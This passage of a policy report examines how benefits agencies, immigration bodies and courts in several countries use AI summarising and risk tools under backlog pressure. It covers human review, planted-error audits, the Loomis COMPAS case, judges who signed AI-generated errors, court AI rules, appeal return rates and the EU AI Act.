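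The British asylum summaries partly fit this pattern, since the minister relied on human review before the Home Office had settled how to evaluate the summaries in general use. But the Home Office had run a trial, and it might have done no more testing even if no human review had been planned. Green gives examples but doesn't compare agencies that promise human review with agencies that don't, so we can't be certain how much the promise itself lowers their standards. Allegheny County also promised human review, yet it disclosed its software fault and let outsiders study it.

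An agency can answer much of the objection by measuring *d* before relying on it. Green would go further and require agencies to publish evidence that their form of human review works, and to get public approval before using the tool.

### How an office could keep its checks working

Managers can decide in advance how much of the time a tool saves should go to checking. If the tool saves the invented office 48 minutes a case, managers could set aside 36 of them for reading original documents and still keep up with new claims. But they could not also clear the old queue within a year, and they would have to tell the minister that it will take longer.

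Staff also need something to check the tool against. The invented office could give officials the original letters alongside the summary and let them phone the claimant. The form of the advice may matter too. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who had to identify which law a piece of online content might break. It compared ordinary AI explanations with "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against possible answers instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance were right 28 percentage points more often. The task was reporting illegal content rather than deciding claims, but an office could try the same approach with its own staff.

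Paperwork rules can push officials towards accepting the tool's answer. Allegheny's workers needed approval to reject a mandatory investigation but not to accept one. Suppose an official handles ten cases a week and must spend 15 minutes writing reasons each time they reject the tool's advice. Rejecting it twice would take half an hour that the official could save by accepting it. If the office instead required three minutes of written reasons in every case, the weekly total would still be half an hour, but agreeing with the tool would save no time. This seems a sensible change, though none of the studies above compared the two rules. The reasons would have to cite something in the case file, or staff would soon paste the same sentence into every case.

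Planted errors could have exposed the weakness of VA's internal reviews, and they can also show whether staff are still catching mistakes. The office could put 20 faulty summaries into the ordinary workload without telling staff which they are, and stop those cases before any letter goes out. Staff who normally catch 80% of errors should find about 16, or about eight if their rate has fallen to 40%. An office that investigates whenever staff find 12 or fewer would detect that drop 98% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. At four hours a file, the exercise would take one official two weeks.

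The exercise also gives staff some practice at spotting errors. An official who decides ten cases a week with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time will see a faulty result only about once every ten weeks, too rarely to learn what one looks like. But the value of the exercise depends on which errors the office plants. A missing sentence about a past arrest is much harder to spot than a made-up date from 1902, so the office should copy its planted errors from real ones that auditors and appeals have uncovered.

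## How far courts have delegated under backlog

American judges have used a risk score in a way that went against a warning in its instructions, even though courts ought to be better than agencies at using a tool without letting it replace their own judgment. Judges can be as short of time as benefits officials, but they work under stricter rules. In most countries they must give reasons, a higher court can overturn them, and no minister may tell them how to decide a case.

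### A risk score reaches sentencing

COMPAS rates offenders from one to ten based on how likely people with similar histories are to commit another crime. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments decide how to place, supervise and treat offenders. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for statewide use in 2012. Judges also saw the scores in reports they received before sentencing.

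One of these reports led to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report rated Loomis a high risk on all three COMPAS scales, but it included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone should go to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

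This extended the tool's use from decisions about how to supervise offenders to decisions about whether to lock them up. Nobody had finished validating the scores on people in Wisconsin either. A defense expert testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence without dissent but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports must warn judges that the formula is secret, that no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high. The court did not require anyone to complete a Wisconsin validation study before judges used the scores.

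The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may still consider the scores when assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. When the choice is between probation and prison, that is almost the same as deciding whether to imprison them. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but an appeal court cannot test that claim.

Backlog had little to do with this. State chief justices and the American Bar Association had promoted such tools as a way to reduce reoffending. Courts can evidently extend a tool's use without pressure from a backlog.

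### What followed Loomis

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. In *Predicting Future Criminals*, Lu (2025) describes the precedent on such tools as still limited and cites a count of more than 60 American jurisdictions that use one before trial. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections was still using COMPAS in fiscal year 2025, starting when people entered its custody.

Judges seem to follow risk scores less than critics feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often overrule them. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in some bail hearings and withheld it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024)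 found that the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

The tools themselves are not very accurate. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given a random defendant who later got into trouble and a random one who did not, the tool rates the first as higher risk 70% of the time.

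*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis by Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), found that sentence lengths in Wisconsin may not match COMPAS risk levels. Some mismatch is appropriate, since a sentence also has to reflect what the person did. Even if the score has little effect on average, it could have mattered a great deal in a few cases.

Judges may well show less restraint with language models than with risk scores. A risk score adds one more number to the file and saves the judge hardly any time. A summary or draft judgment can save hours, so a judge with a long list of cases has a much stronger reason to rely on it.

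### Five court systems

| Courts | Cases waiting | Tools | Furthest step of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 80,829 in the Crown Court and 380,230 in magistrates' courts (June 2026) | Listing tool and legal assistants, in preparation; transcription of tribunal judges' notes, on trial | Sorting, if the listing tool goes ahead |
| Brazil | About 80 million (end of 2024) | Victor, MARIA and STJ Logos | Recommendation |
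| India | More than 50 million (2025) | SUPACE, SUVAS and CourtNav | Search and summary |
| Germany | More than 10,000 diesel appeals at one court (2022) | OLGA | Sorting |
| United States | No single national figure | Chatbots that individual judges and their staff choose | Decision with sign-off |

In England and Wales, the backlog is plainly a motive for turning to AI. Ministry of Justice figures show that the magistrates' court backlog is 70% higher than at the end of 2019, and the ministry's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that the median age of open Crown Court cases rose 14% in a year. Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, recommended AI as one way to cut the delays, though not as a substitute for human judgment (Szaniszlo, *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*).

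The most advanced plan concerns listing, which means deciding when and where each case will be heard. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026), 25% of Crown Court trials in 2025 did not go ahead on the day and needed a new date. Another 31% "cracked", usually because the defendant pleaded guilty at the last moment. The remaining 44% took place as planned. Suppose a court books two trials for one courtroom and each independently has a 44% chance of going ahead. The courtroom has no trial on 31% of days (0.56²), compared with 56% if the court books only one, but on 19% of days (0.44²) both trials are ready and one has to be postponed. Better predictions of which trials will go ahead could reduce both empty courtrooms and postponements without involving software in verdicts.

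Ministers and judges differ on how far along this AI listing tool is. The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, published on 9 June 2026, says judges are already planning to use it to find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. Five weeks later, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) referred only to exploring the use of AI in listing. The government acknowledged in a February statement to the UK Parliament that listing is the judges' responsibility, so the choice to use the tool is theirs.

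The judges' new listing rules, in force since October, prioritize cases by the human effect of delay. A tool that favors trial-ready cases could work against this. It would move a case down the list if the prosecution was late with its evidence, even if a frightened witness was waiting. A fair test would need to measure who waits longer as well as how many courtrooms stand empty. Sue Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee that AI might eventually predict which trials will crack (end without a trial on the day), according to the Law Gazette. She compared AI's role to doing the laundry "so that judges can do the art".

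The New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) describes the technology for the Crown Court's AI legal assistants as "yet to be developed". The assistants would help with research and case analysis, including search and summary, and the Ministry of Justice has promised to trial them in controlled settings first. The ministry is also testing transcription for judges in the immigration and asylum tribunals, after giving probation officers a similar tool. It chose to run a new trial for the new users and a different kind of record, rather than roll the tool out to the tribunals based on the probation results.

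Most of the government's latest remedies are more conventional. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announces £17.4 million for first hearings by video from police stations and up to £5 million for staff to keep cases moving. It does not mention AI. In the judges' response, Carr blamed the backlog above all on years of underinvestment.

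Some British judges are using AI tools they already have. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, disclosed in *Evans v HMRC* that Microsoft's Copilot had summarized the documents for a decision made without a hearing. This use is known only because McNall chose to mention it. McNall had checked the summaries, treated them as a first draft and not used AI for legal research.

Brazil has moved furthest with official tools. Its judges each close more than 2,000 cases a year on average, which leaves a judge who works 1,800 hours less than 54 minutes per case, including hearings. In about seven years, the country's highest courts went from using AI to sort appeals to using it for recommendations. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court introduced Victor, which sorts appeals by legal topic. In December 2024 it added MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports with generative AI. Two months later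 the Superior Court of Justice, which hears appeals on ordinary federal law, launched STJ Logos, which drafts reports and analyzes whether an appeal is admissible. An inadmissible appeal goes no further, so a judge who accepts that analysis may have settled the case.

India's backlog is similar in scale, but its official tools do less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists SUVAS, which translates judgments, and SUPACE, a research aid that the Supreme Court launched in 2021. The government still described SUPACE as experimental in 2025. A newer tool, *CourtNav* (2026), finds passages in long court documents, shows them to the judge and gives no answer if it finds nothing. It makes no recommendations, though like any search tool it can miss a passage.

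In Germany, car buyers who sued over rigged diesel engines overwhelmed the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart with thousands of near-identical appeals. Repetitive claims like these suit software well. OLGA, which IBM built for the court, groups the cases by features such as engine type and helps judges find the relevant passages. IBM has publicized an estimate that OLGA could halve the time a case takes, but this is the supplier's own figure and not a measured result. German courts have also, for decades, fully automated payment orders for undisputed debts, though a debtor who objects can take the case to a judge.

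American courts don't fit well with the theory that backlogs drive AI adoption. Brunette (2025), in *Government Legal Department Report*, summarizes a survey of court and government legal staff by the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. The survey attributes backlogs to staff shortages, yet more than half of respondents said their organizations had no plans to use generative AI. Budgets and slow approval were the biggest barriers. Some judges have gone much further than their institutions. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes a judge named Goddard who uses AI for tasks ranging from routine work to first drafts of orders, under guidelines written for her own chambers.

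### Judges who signed AI-made errors

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. That summer Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion with similar faults. The ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reports that both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors.

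In October the judges admitted that their staff had used AI. The Washington Times (2025) reports that one blamed a law school intern and the other a clerk, but each judge had signed the final ruling. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) adds that neither ruling had gone through the usual review in the judge's chambers.

These rulings reached the "decision with sign-off" step in the definition of delegation used for the agencies, even though no court had approved a tool for that purpose. A list of official tools can therefore badly understate how much work courts have delegated to AI.

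Neither judge's explanation shows that a backlog was to blame. Wingate's order was urgent, and urgency can cause haste even in a court with no backlog. A Brazilian case offers a more direct link. In 2023 the national judicial council investigated a federal judge over a ruling that cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. The judge called it a mere mistake and blamed judges' excessive workload. That explanation is an excuse as well as evidence, but it is consistent with the experiments on time pressure.

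Wingate responded by having a second law clerk independently review every draft, according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025). This would probably catch invented people and misquoted laws, but it takes up another clerk's time on every ruling.

Errors can enter a court's rulings even when the court does not use AI itself. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order because the trial judge had signed a draft by one side's lawyer that relied on nonexistent cases. Busy American judges often ask the winning lawyer to draft the order, so the lawyer's text can enter a judgment with very little checking.

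It is unclear how often judges have made such mistakes since. In June 2026 Andrew Thomas, vice chair of the Criminal Bar Association in England, told the Law Gazette that there were plenty of examples of lawyers and judges relying on AI-drafted documents without checking them, but he gave no count. The known American cases were discovered because the errors were glaring and a litigant had a reason to look for them, so subtler errors may have gone unnoticed.

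### The limits courts set for themselves

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, too late for either ruling. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) wrote that the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that users verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it. The office described these as general suggestions, and the courts declined to give Bloomberg Government a copy of the guidance. The letter mentions no audit of how chambers use AI. Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, has called for formal rules instead, according to the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

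In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family fees, and quoted ChatGPT's answers in the ruling. In decision T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because the judge had decided the case before consulting ChatGPT. The court held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, required judges to be open about using it, and ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

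The court's distinction makes sense, but outsiders can rarely check it, because a judge who decides first and then asks an AI for supporting arguments leaves much the same text as one who asks the AI first and then agrees with it. The court could examine the Cartagena case only because the judge had been unusually open about using AI.

In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India issued a stricter policy for the trial courts it supervises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the policy bans generative AI for reaching decisions or for legal reasoning, but allows it for administration and translation if someone verifies the result. Courts must also record each use, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action. But the records depend on staff reporting their own use, and an intern can easily use a chatbot on a phone without recording it.

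Brazil's national judicial council, which oversees the courts, took almost the opposite approach in Resolution 615 of March 2025. The resolution allows generative AI to help write judgments under human supervision, but bans tools that support rulings by predicting crime or reoffending from people's personal traits or behavior. COMPAS would be very unlikely to meet that rule. Courts must register their tools, and a national committee supervises the system. A judge who uses AI to help draft a ruling may choose whether to tell the parties, but the court's system must automatically log the use for monitoring and possible audit.

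An automatic log is much better evidence than a promise because it doesn't rely on a busy judge's memory. But it covers only the tools inside the court's system, and the losing party may never learn that there is anything to ask about. In England and Wales, criminal justice agencies have agreed that AI should assist human decisions and that transparency requirements are needed. This agreement leaves open what judges must disclose and who would check.

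### Reserved for judges, or already shaped by drafts

On paper, courts limit AI more strictly than agencies do. None of the tools above decides a contested case alone, whereas VA's software has granted survivors' claims without any official seeing them. Judges have not always followed risk scores, and many courts have been slow to adopt AI despite long queues.

Yet these limits mostly protect the final decision, not the work leading up to it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) notes that European inventories of court technology include tools that summarize case materials or generate draft reasoning for judges. A judge who starts from a draft needs a reason to depart from it, but no longer has to find a reason for every conclusion. Writing reasons has forced judges to spend some time with the file, so the duty to give reasons protects people less if a model can produce plausible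 ones in a minute.

Public reasons still matter because they let litigants in Mississippi and New Jersey quickly catch invented facts, which a benefits claimant who receives a standard letter could hardly do. But they show only what the judge relied on. If a summary omitted a document, the document will be missing from the judgment too, and the losing side has to notice that and be able to afford an appeal.

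Judicial independence may help a court system resist a bad official tool better than an agency would, but it may also make unofficial use harder to detect. A minister cannot order judges to accept a tool's drafts to meet a target, as a benefits manager might order staff to. For the same reason, nobody can easily inspect what happens in a judge's chambers. American courts have blocked some of the Social Security Administration's attempts to supervise its own judges.

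*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that language models, even those from different companies, disagree with each other about legal questions much less than people do. Supporters of AI drafting can cite this consistency, but the paper advises against letting AI draft decisions. Models may agree because they read the law well or because they learned the same mistakes from similar texts. If every judge in a country starts from the same draft, an appeal court may see fewer conflicting rulings, which are often how it discovers a bad legal rule.

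The evidence suggests that courts keep formal control of decisions but already use software in the reading and writing that lead up to them. Nobody yet knows how much this changes outcomes. Researchers could use Brazil's logs to answer part of the question if its courts let them compare each AI draft with the signed ruling. A high share of unchanged drafts would not prove carelessness, because the drafts may be good. It would be more worrying if judges with the longest queues changed the fewest drafts and higher courts overturned more of their rulings.

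An experiment could measure the influence of drafts more directly. Researchers could give 400 judges the same closed case, half with a draft that allows the appeal and half with one that dismisses it. A sample of that size would be large enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how the judges ruled. If some judges in each group also had to finish by lunchtime, the researchers could begin to see whether time pressure makes judges more likely to follow the draft.

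## Does faster processing shrink the backlog?

An office can decide more cases every week and still not reduce its queue, because some of the cases it decides return to it. Yet the usual reason for accepting a tool's mistakes, in both courts and agencies, is that the tool will shorten the queue.

### Decisions that come back

The number of cases that an office closes for good is

decisions × (1 − return rate).

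Suppose the invented benefits office decides 1,000 cases a week and 10% come back, so it closes 900. A tool then raises output to 1,300, but officials check less carefully and 30% come back, so the office closes 910. With 1,050 new claims a week, its queue, including returned cases, grows by 140 a week instead of 150. If the return rate had stayed at 10%, the office would have closed 1,170 cases a week and the queue would have shrunk by 120 a week.

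The formula treats a returned case as no more work than a new one, though appeals often take longer. If appeals go to a separate tribunal, the office's queue shrinks no matter how many people appeal, and a minister can truthfully announce progress while the total number of people waiting goes up. A returned case doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, since people also appeal correct refusals or find new evidence.

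### Reviews of veterans' claims

VA counts a claim as part of its backlog after 125 days, according to The War Horse. *Faster, Better, or Both?* (The Nimitz Group, 2026), a summary of a congressional hearing, reports that this backlog fell by more than two-thirds, from over 264,000 claims to about 83,000. But *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that pending "higher-level reviews", in which a more senior official decides a claim again on the same evidence, have doubled since President Trump took office in January 2025. Paul Rushing, a veteran Katz interviewed, received a denial letter that mentioned medical problems he did not have, and he concluded that someone had pasted in text from another veteran's case.

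The number of reviews was rising well before 2025. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) gives VA's totals as 141,501 in fiscal year 2023, 217,781 in 2024 and 283,975 in 2025. Supplemental claims, in which a veteran returns with new evidence, rose from 395,649 to 685,669 over the same period. Hennings, a lawyer for veterans and a former appeals judge, links most of the growth in supplemental claims to the PACT Act. The combined success rate for reviews and supplemental claims fell from about 45% to 41%. If hurried staff had been wrongly refusing many more people, that rate would probably have risen.

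Pending reviews can also double without any extra mistakes. Suppose 5,500 reviews arrive each week, close to VA's volume in 2025, and 55,000 are waiting. If managers move a fifth of the reviewers to new claims, the number waiting grows by 1,100 a week and doubles in 50 weeks. VA's Margarita Devlin told the hearing that the appeal rate had remained at about 11% to 13%. If so, the longer queue for reviews has more to do with how many claims VA decides and where it puts its staff than with a change in the return rate.

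VA's figures make it hard to follow a veteran from the first claim to the last decision. If a reviewer finds that VA failed to gather required evidence, VA opens a new supplemental claim with its own 125-day target. VA Office of Inspector General's *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act*, which uses older data, found that veterans in this position waited an average of 196 days in total, which would count as on time at both stages if each took 98 days.

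At the next level up, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, pending cases have fallen to 169,747, the lowest since September 2020, according to Audacy's *Board of Veterans’ Appeals 92,000 appeals by 92nd birthday*. The board issues nearly 2,550 decisions a week, but in fiscal year 2025, 39% of its decisions sent at least part of the case back for more work, according to Hennings's tables. At that rate, about 1,000 decisions a week send work back. The returned cases leave the board's count, and VA records them as new supplemental claims.

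Automation also may not have caused the drop in the backlog. *Ranking Member Takano’s Remarks at Hearing on VA Disability Claims Backlog* (House Veterans’ Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) cites a forecast that VA made in October 2022. VA expected the PACT Act to push the backlog to about 450,000 a year later, before it fell to roughly 100,000 by February 2025. The backlog actually peaked at about 425,000 in summer 2024 and reached 100,000 about a year later than forecast. Takano, the committee's senior Democrat, has a partisan interest in denying the administration credit, and VA may have assumed some automation in its forecast. But because VA predicted the drop more than two years in advance, the drop is weak evidence that anything VA did in 2025 reduced the backlog.

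### Hurrying without AI

The Home Office sped up British asylum decisions before it brought in AI, which helps to separate the effects of haste from those of AI.

| Date | Cases awaiting a first decision | Asylum appeals pending | Total | AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 134,046 | About 7,600 | 141,647 | None in general use |
| June 2024 | 85,839 | 33,227 | 119,066 | Summaries on trial in two units |
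| March 2026 | 35,744 | 87,450 | 123,194 | Search tool for all caseworkers since July 2025 |
| June 2026 | 32,401 | 90,341 | 122,742 | Summaries as well, since late April |

*Asylum appeal backlog at record high, new figures show* gives the totals for the first three dates, and The Independent gives the first-decision figure for June 2023. Between June 2023 and June 2024, the first-decision queue fell by about 48,000 cases while appeals rose by nearly 26,000, offsetting more than half of the fall. Over the next 21 months, the first-decision queue fell by another 50,000 and appeals rose by 54,000. The summaries went live after that, so they cannot have caused this shift.

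The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, says in *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system* that it had warned in 2023 that faster first decisions were creating new backlogs in appeals and sending more homeless people to local councils. It also followed 5,000 people who applied for asylum in January 2023. Nearly three years later, 56% still had no final outcome, and 25% of the whole group were waiting for an appeal decision.

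Haste is only one possible cause of the appeals. A stricter policy would also increase them, even if officials read every file in full, because officials would refuse more applicants. *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (Electronic Immigration Network, 2026) reports that the share of applicants who received protection fell to 38% in the year to June 2026, and that for Syrians it fell from 98% to 10%. The auditors found that 68% of refused applicants appealed in 2024–25. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would lead to about 4,200 appeals if officials granted 38% of claims, and about 2,700 if they granted 60%.

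The tribunal also lacks capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, the immigration and asylum chamber completed 14,000 cases, a third more than a year earlier, but received 32,000 new appeals, Electronic Immigration Network reports. A parliamentary committee complained in June 2026 that capacity for appeals had not kept up with the faster casework.

The US immigration courts had a similar experience while they were still asking Congress for money for AI transcription. They completed about 93,000 more cases in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024. Appeals rose from 50,426 to 99,603 in the same year, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026). That increase equals more than half of the extra completions, and it raised appeals from about 7% of completed cases to about 12%. The comparison is rough because some appeals concern the previous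 year's decisions and the government was changing its immigration policy at the same time. The appeals body also completed fewer cases than the year before, so its backlog grew from 138,791 to 202,803.

Officials can also cut corners on a large scale on their own. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) began with a tip that a manager in Philadelphia let one employee "blindly" approve hundreds of decisions a day. VA has since set up monitoring that flags unusually high output.

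Rushed decisions may be enough to send cases back even without AI, and nobody has yet measured how much AI adds to the problem. Open Rights Group warned in *Automating the hostile environment* that errors in the asylum summaries could lead to more appeals. That is plausible, but it will take time to test. Appeals in the immigration and asylum chamber take an average of 58 weeks, so most appeals against decisions that caseworkers made with the summaries in May 2026 will not reach an outcome until mid-2027 or later.

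### Claimants with chatbots

Claimants, like agencies, have access to AI. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes between workers and employers, expected its workload to grow by more than 70% over the three years to June 2026. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the commission's president, Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI use by potential litigants was the main cause. The government also widened the commission's powers in those years, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports that the growth came from traditional kinds of claims, such as unfair dismissal.

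AI probably does not account for all of the increase. After a 70% rise, about 41 of every 100 cases are additional. Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop* reports that about 40% of the applicants surveyed in the commission's research had used AI. AI could therefore explain the whole rise only if nearly all of them would not have applied without it. However, some applicants may not have admitted using it. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that commission members saw signs of AI in 50% to 75% of their cases in the six months to March 2026, but that count includes employers' documents.

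Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* explains that chatbots bring in more claims by pointing people who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim towards a different kind of claim, and by removing some of the effort that used to put people off. Lipsky described agencies rationing their services by requiring such effort. Some of the new claimants will have good cases that they would once have abandoned, while others will have little chance of winning but trust a chatbot that told them otherwise.

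Since August 2026 the commission has required people to disclose their use of generative AI in documents they file. The draft rules also required them to confirm that they had checked the document. Anyone who ignores the requirements may have their document disregarded, have to pay the other side's costs, or lose the case. These requirements may improve the documents, but they probably won't much reduce the number of people who file. The commission is also overhauling its internal processes, according to Enciso in *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. Caseload growth of 70% in three years is about 19% a year, so even a tool that made staff 30% faster would keep up for only about 18 months.

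In Britain, the presidents of the employment tribunals reported in March 2026 that claims were up 39% in a year and blamed AI-generated submissions, according to didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case*. BCLP's *Record backlog at the employment tribunal in England and Wales* puts open cases at 68,192 in January 2026, up from 45,751 a year before, but completed cases also fell by 19.6% to 27,398. At their earlier pace, the tribunals would have completed about 6,700 more, equal to 30% of the backlog's growth. Labour Hub's *‘Four years for a hearing’* (2026) reports that there are 19% fewer judges than in 2022 and that the government plans fewer sitting days.

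The two causes overlap, because longer claims take longer to decide. Jessica Bass, an employment lawyer, told Scottish Legal News that AI-generated claims can run to hundreds of pages. Danielle Parsons, another employment lawyer, replied that the delays began long before generative AI and that the technology can help workers who cannot afford a lawyer. Tribunals may order a party to pay costs if it relies on AI-written documents that nobody checked properly, according to Blake Morgan's *Increasing concern about employment tribunal backlog* (2026).

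New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority have seen similar patterns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. An office in this position may buy an AI tool to summarize letters that people used a language model to lengthen.

### Savings taken as staff cuts

If a tool makes officials 30% faster, a finance ministry may cut the hypothetical office's staff from 100 to 77, since 77 people can now decide the same 1,000 cases a week. Taxpayers save money, but the queue grows as it did before the tool, so the office can no longer justify extra errors by pointing to waiting claimants.

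The US tax service has lost 27% of its workforce. Its internal taxpayer advocate found that the service got through the 2025 filing season without major disruption but called the outlook for 2026 "markedly different", according to AM 920 The Answer's *IRS faces stiff challenges in 2026 tax season* (2026). The remaining staff would have to work about 37% faster to match the old output, while also learning a complicated new tax law.

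VA has so far done better than its critics predicted. In 2025 it planned to cut about 72,000 jobs across the department, and Democrats warned that its record output would not last (The Fulcrum, *VA Announces Record Efficiency Amid Potential Staffing Cuts*, 2025). It processed 3.11 million claims in fiscal year 2026, slightly more than the year before (Higham, *Are Veterans Better or Worse Off After 2 Years of Trump?*, 2026). Staff did some of this work on overtime, which Devlin agreed at the April hearing was no long-term solution. VA doesn't measure the quality of overtime decisions separately.

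### Queues that did shrink

VA's survivors' claims are the best example of a queue that shrank with the help of automation. Pending claims for the main survivors' benefit fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026, GovCIO Media reports. The software that decides some of these claims can only grant them, and a family that gets the full benefit has little reason to appeal, so few of the software's decisions should come back to VA. Its incomplete letters could still lead to disputes over later claims. VA also gave these claims priority and extra staff, and the queue could grow again if it moves those staff elsewhere.

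New Zealand's winter payment goes further, because paying people automatically prevents most of a queue from forming. Both cases involve favorable decisions under fairly clear rules, so neither is good evidence that a summarizing tool would shorten a queue of disputed claims, where refusals are common and lead to appeals.

### A test of whether the tool clears the queue

VA could find out with a staggered rollout. It has 57 regional offices, and it plans to extend its decision-support tool to more conditions, according to Government Executive. For each new condition, it could draw lots and give the tool to 19 offices immediately, another 19 six months later, and the rest six months after that. The offices still waiting would serve as the comparison group. A new law or a national hiring freeze would affect all the offices at the same time, so researchers would not mistake it for an effect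 of the tool. VA's work queue can distribute claims nationally, so each claim in the experiment would have to stay in the office where it started.

To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of haste, half of the offices in each group could keep their old output targets while the other half got higher ones. If returns rose only in offices with higher targets, haste would be the likely cause. If they also rose in offices that had the tool and the old targets, the tool itself might be a cause.

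Researchers would need to follow claims for at least 18 months and record the total time to a final outcome, the share that came back and the share of those that succeeded. They should also count the staff hours spent on reviews and appeals, because a tool that saves an hour on the first decision may add three later. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 12% to 14% would take about 4,400 claims in each group if the offices were otherwise alike. Real offices differ, so the experiment would need more claims, but VA processes about 60,000 a week.

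VA publishes its review figures only as national totals, though Hennings says the data for individual offices exist. Evaluation is harder in Britain, where the National Audit Office found that the Home Office, the tribunals and local councils share no single identifier for each person in their records. The Home Office also gave the summaries to all its asylum caseworkers at once, leaving no comparison group. It could still withhold the summary in a random fifth of new cases, and match those cases to the tribunal's records by hand if necessary.

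## Can law keep a tool within its tested use, or end that use?

The Home Office could give the asylum summaries to every caseworker at once because no British law requires a comparison group. Legislators and governments elsewhere have tried to make agencies test a tool before they use it, and again when the use changes. Their rules cover the first use fairly well, but are weaker when an agency adds a new group of cases, and weaker still when its staff stop reading the file.

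### The EU AI Act and the supplier's stated purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools for deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum claims and helping judges apply the law. The supplier must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the act's requirements. For most public-sector tools, the supplier does this check itself.

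These duties depend on the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this means the use the supplier intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use" in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A narrow statement of purpose could closely match a validated use, but the supplier writes the statement and can make it broad. If the invented benefits office's supplier had described its tool as suitable for "medical letters in disability claims", the office could move from letters about back pain to letters about depression and stay within that purpose. The supplier should then have tested the tool on letters about depression too, but the supplier itself would check whether it had.

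According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, takes on the supplier's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the act or changes the intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

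It is unclear whether using a tool on a new group of people is enough. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen applicants for entry-level shop jobs and later uses it for every job it advertises. The software and the kind of data stay the same. CERRE considers both this case and a supplier's replacement of the underlying language model open questions, and wants official guidance on them.

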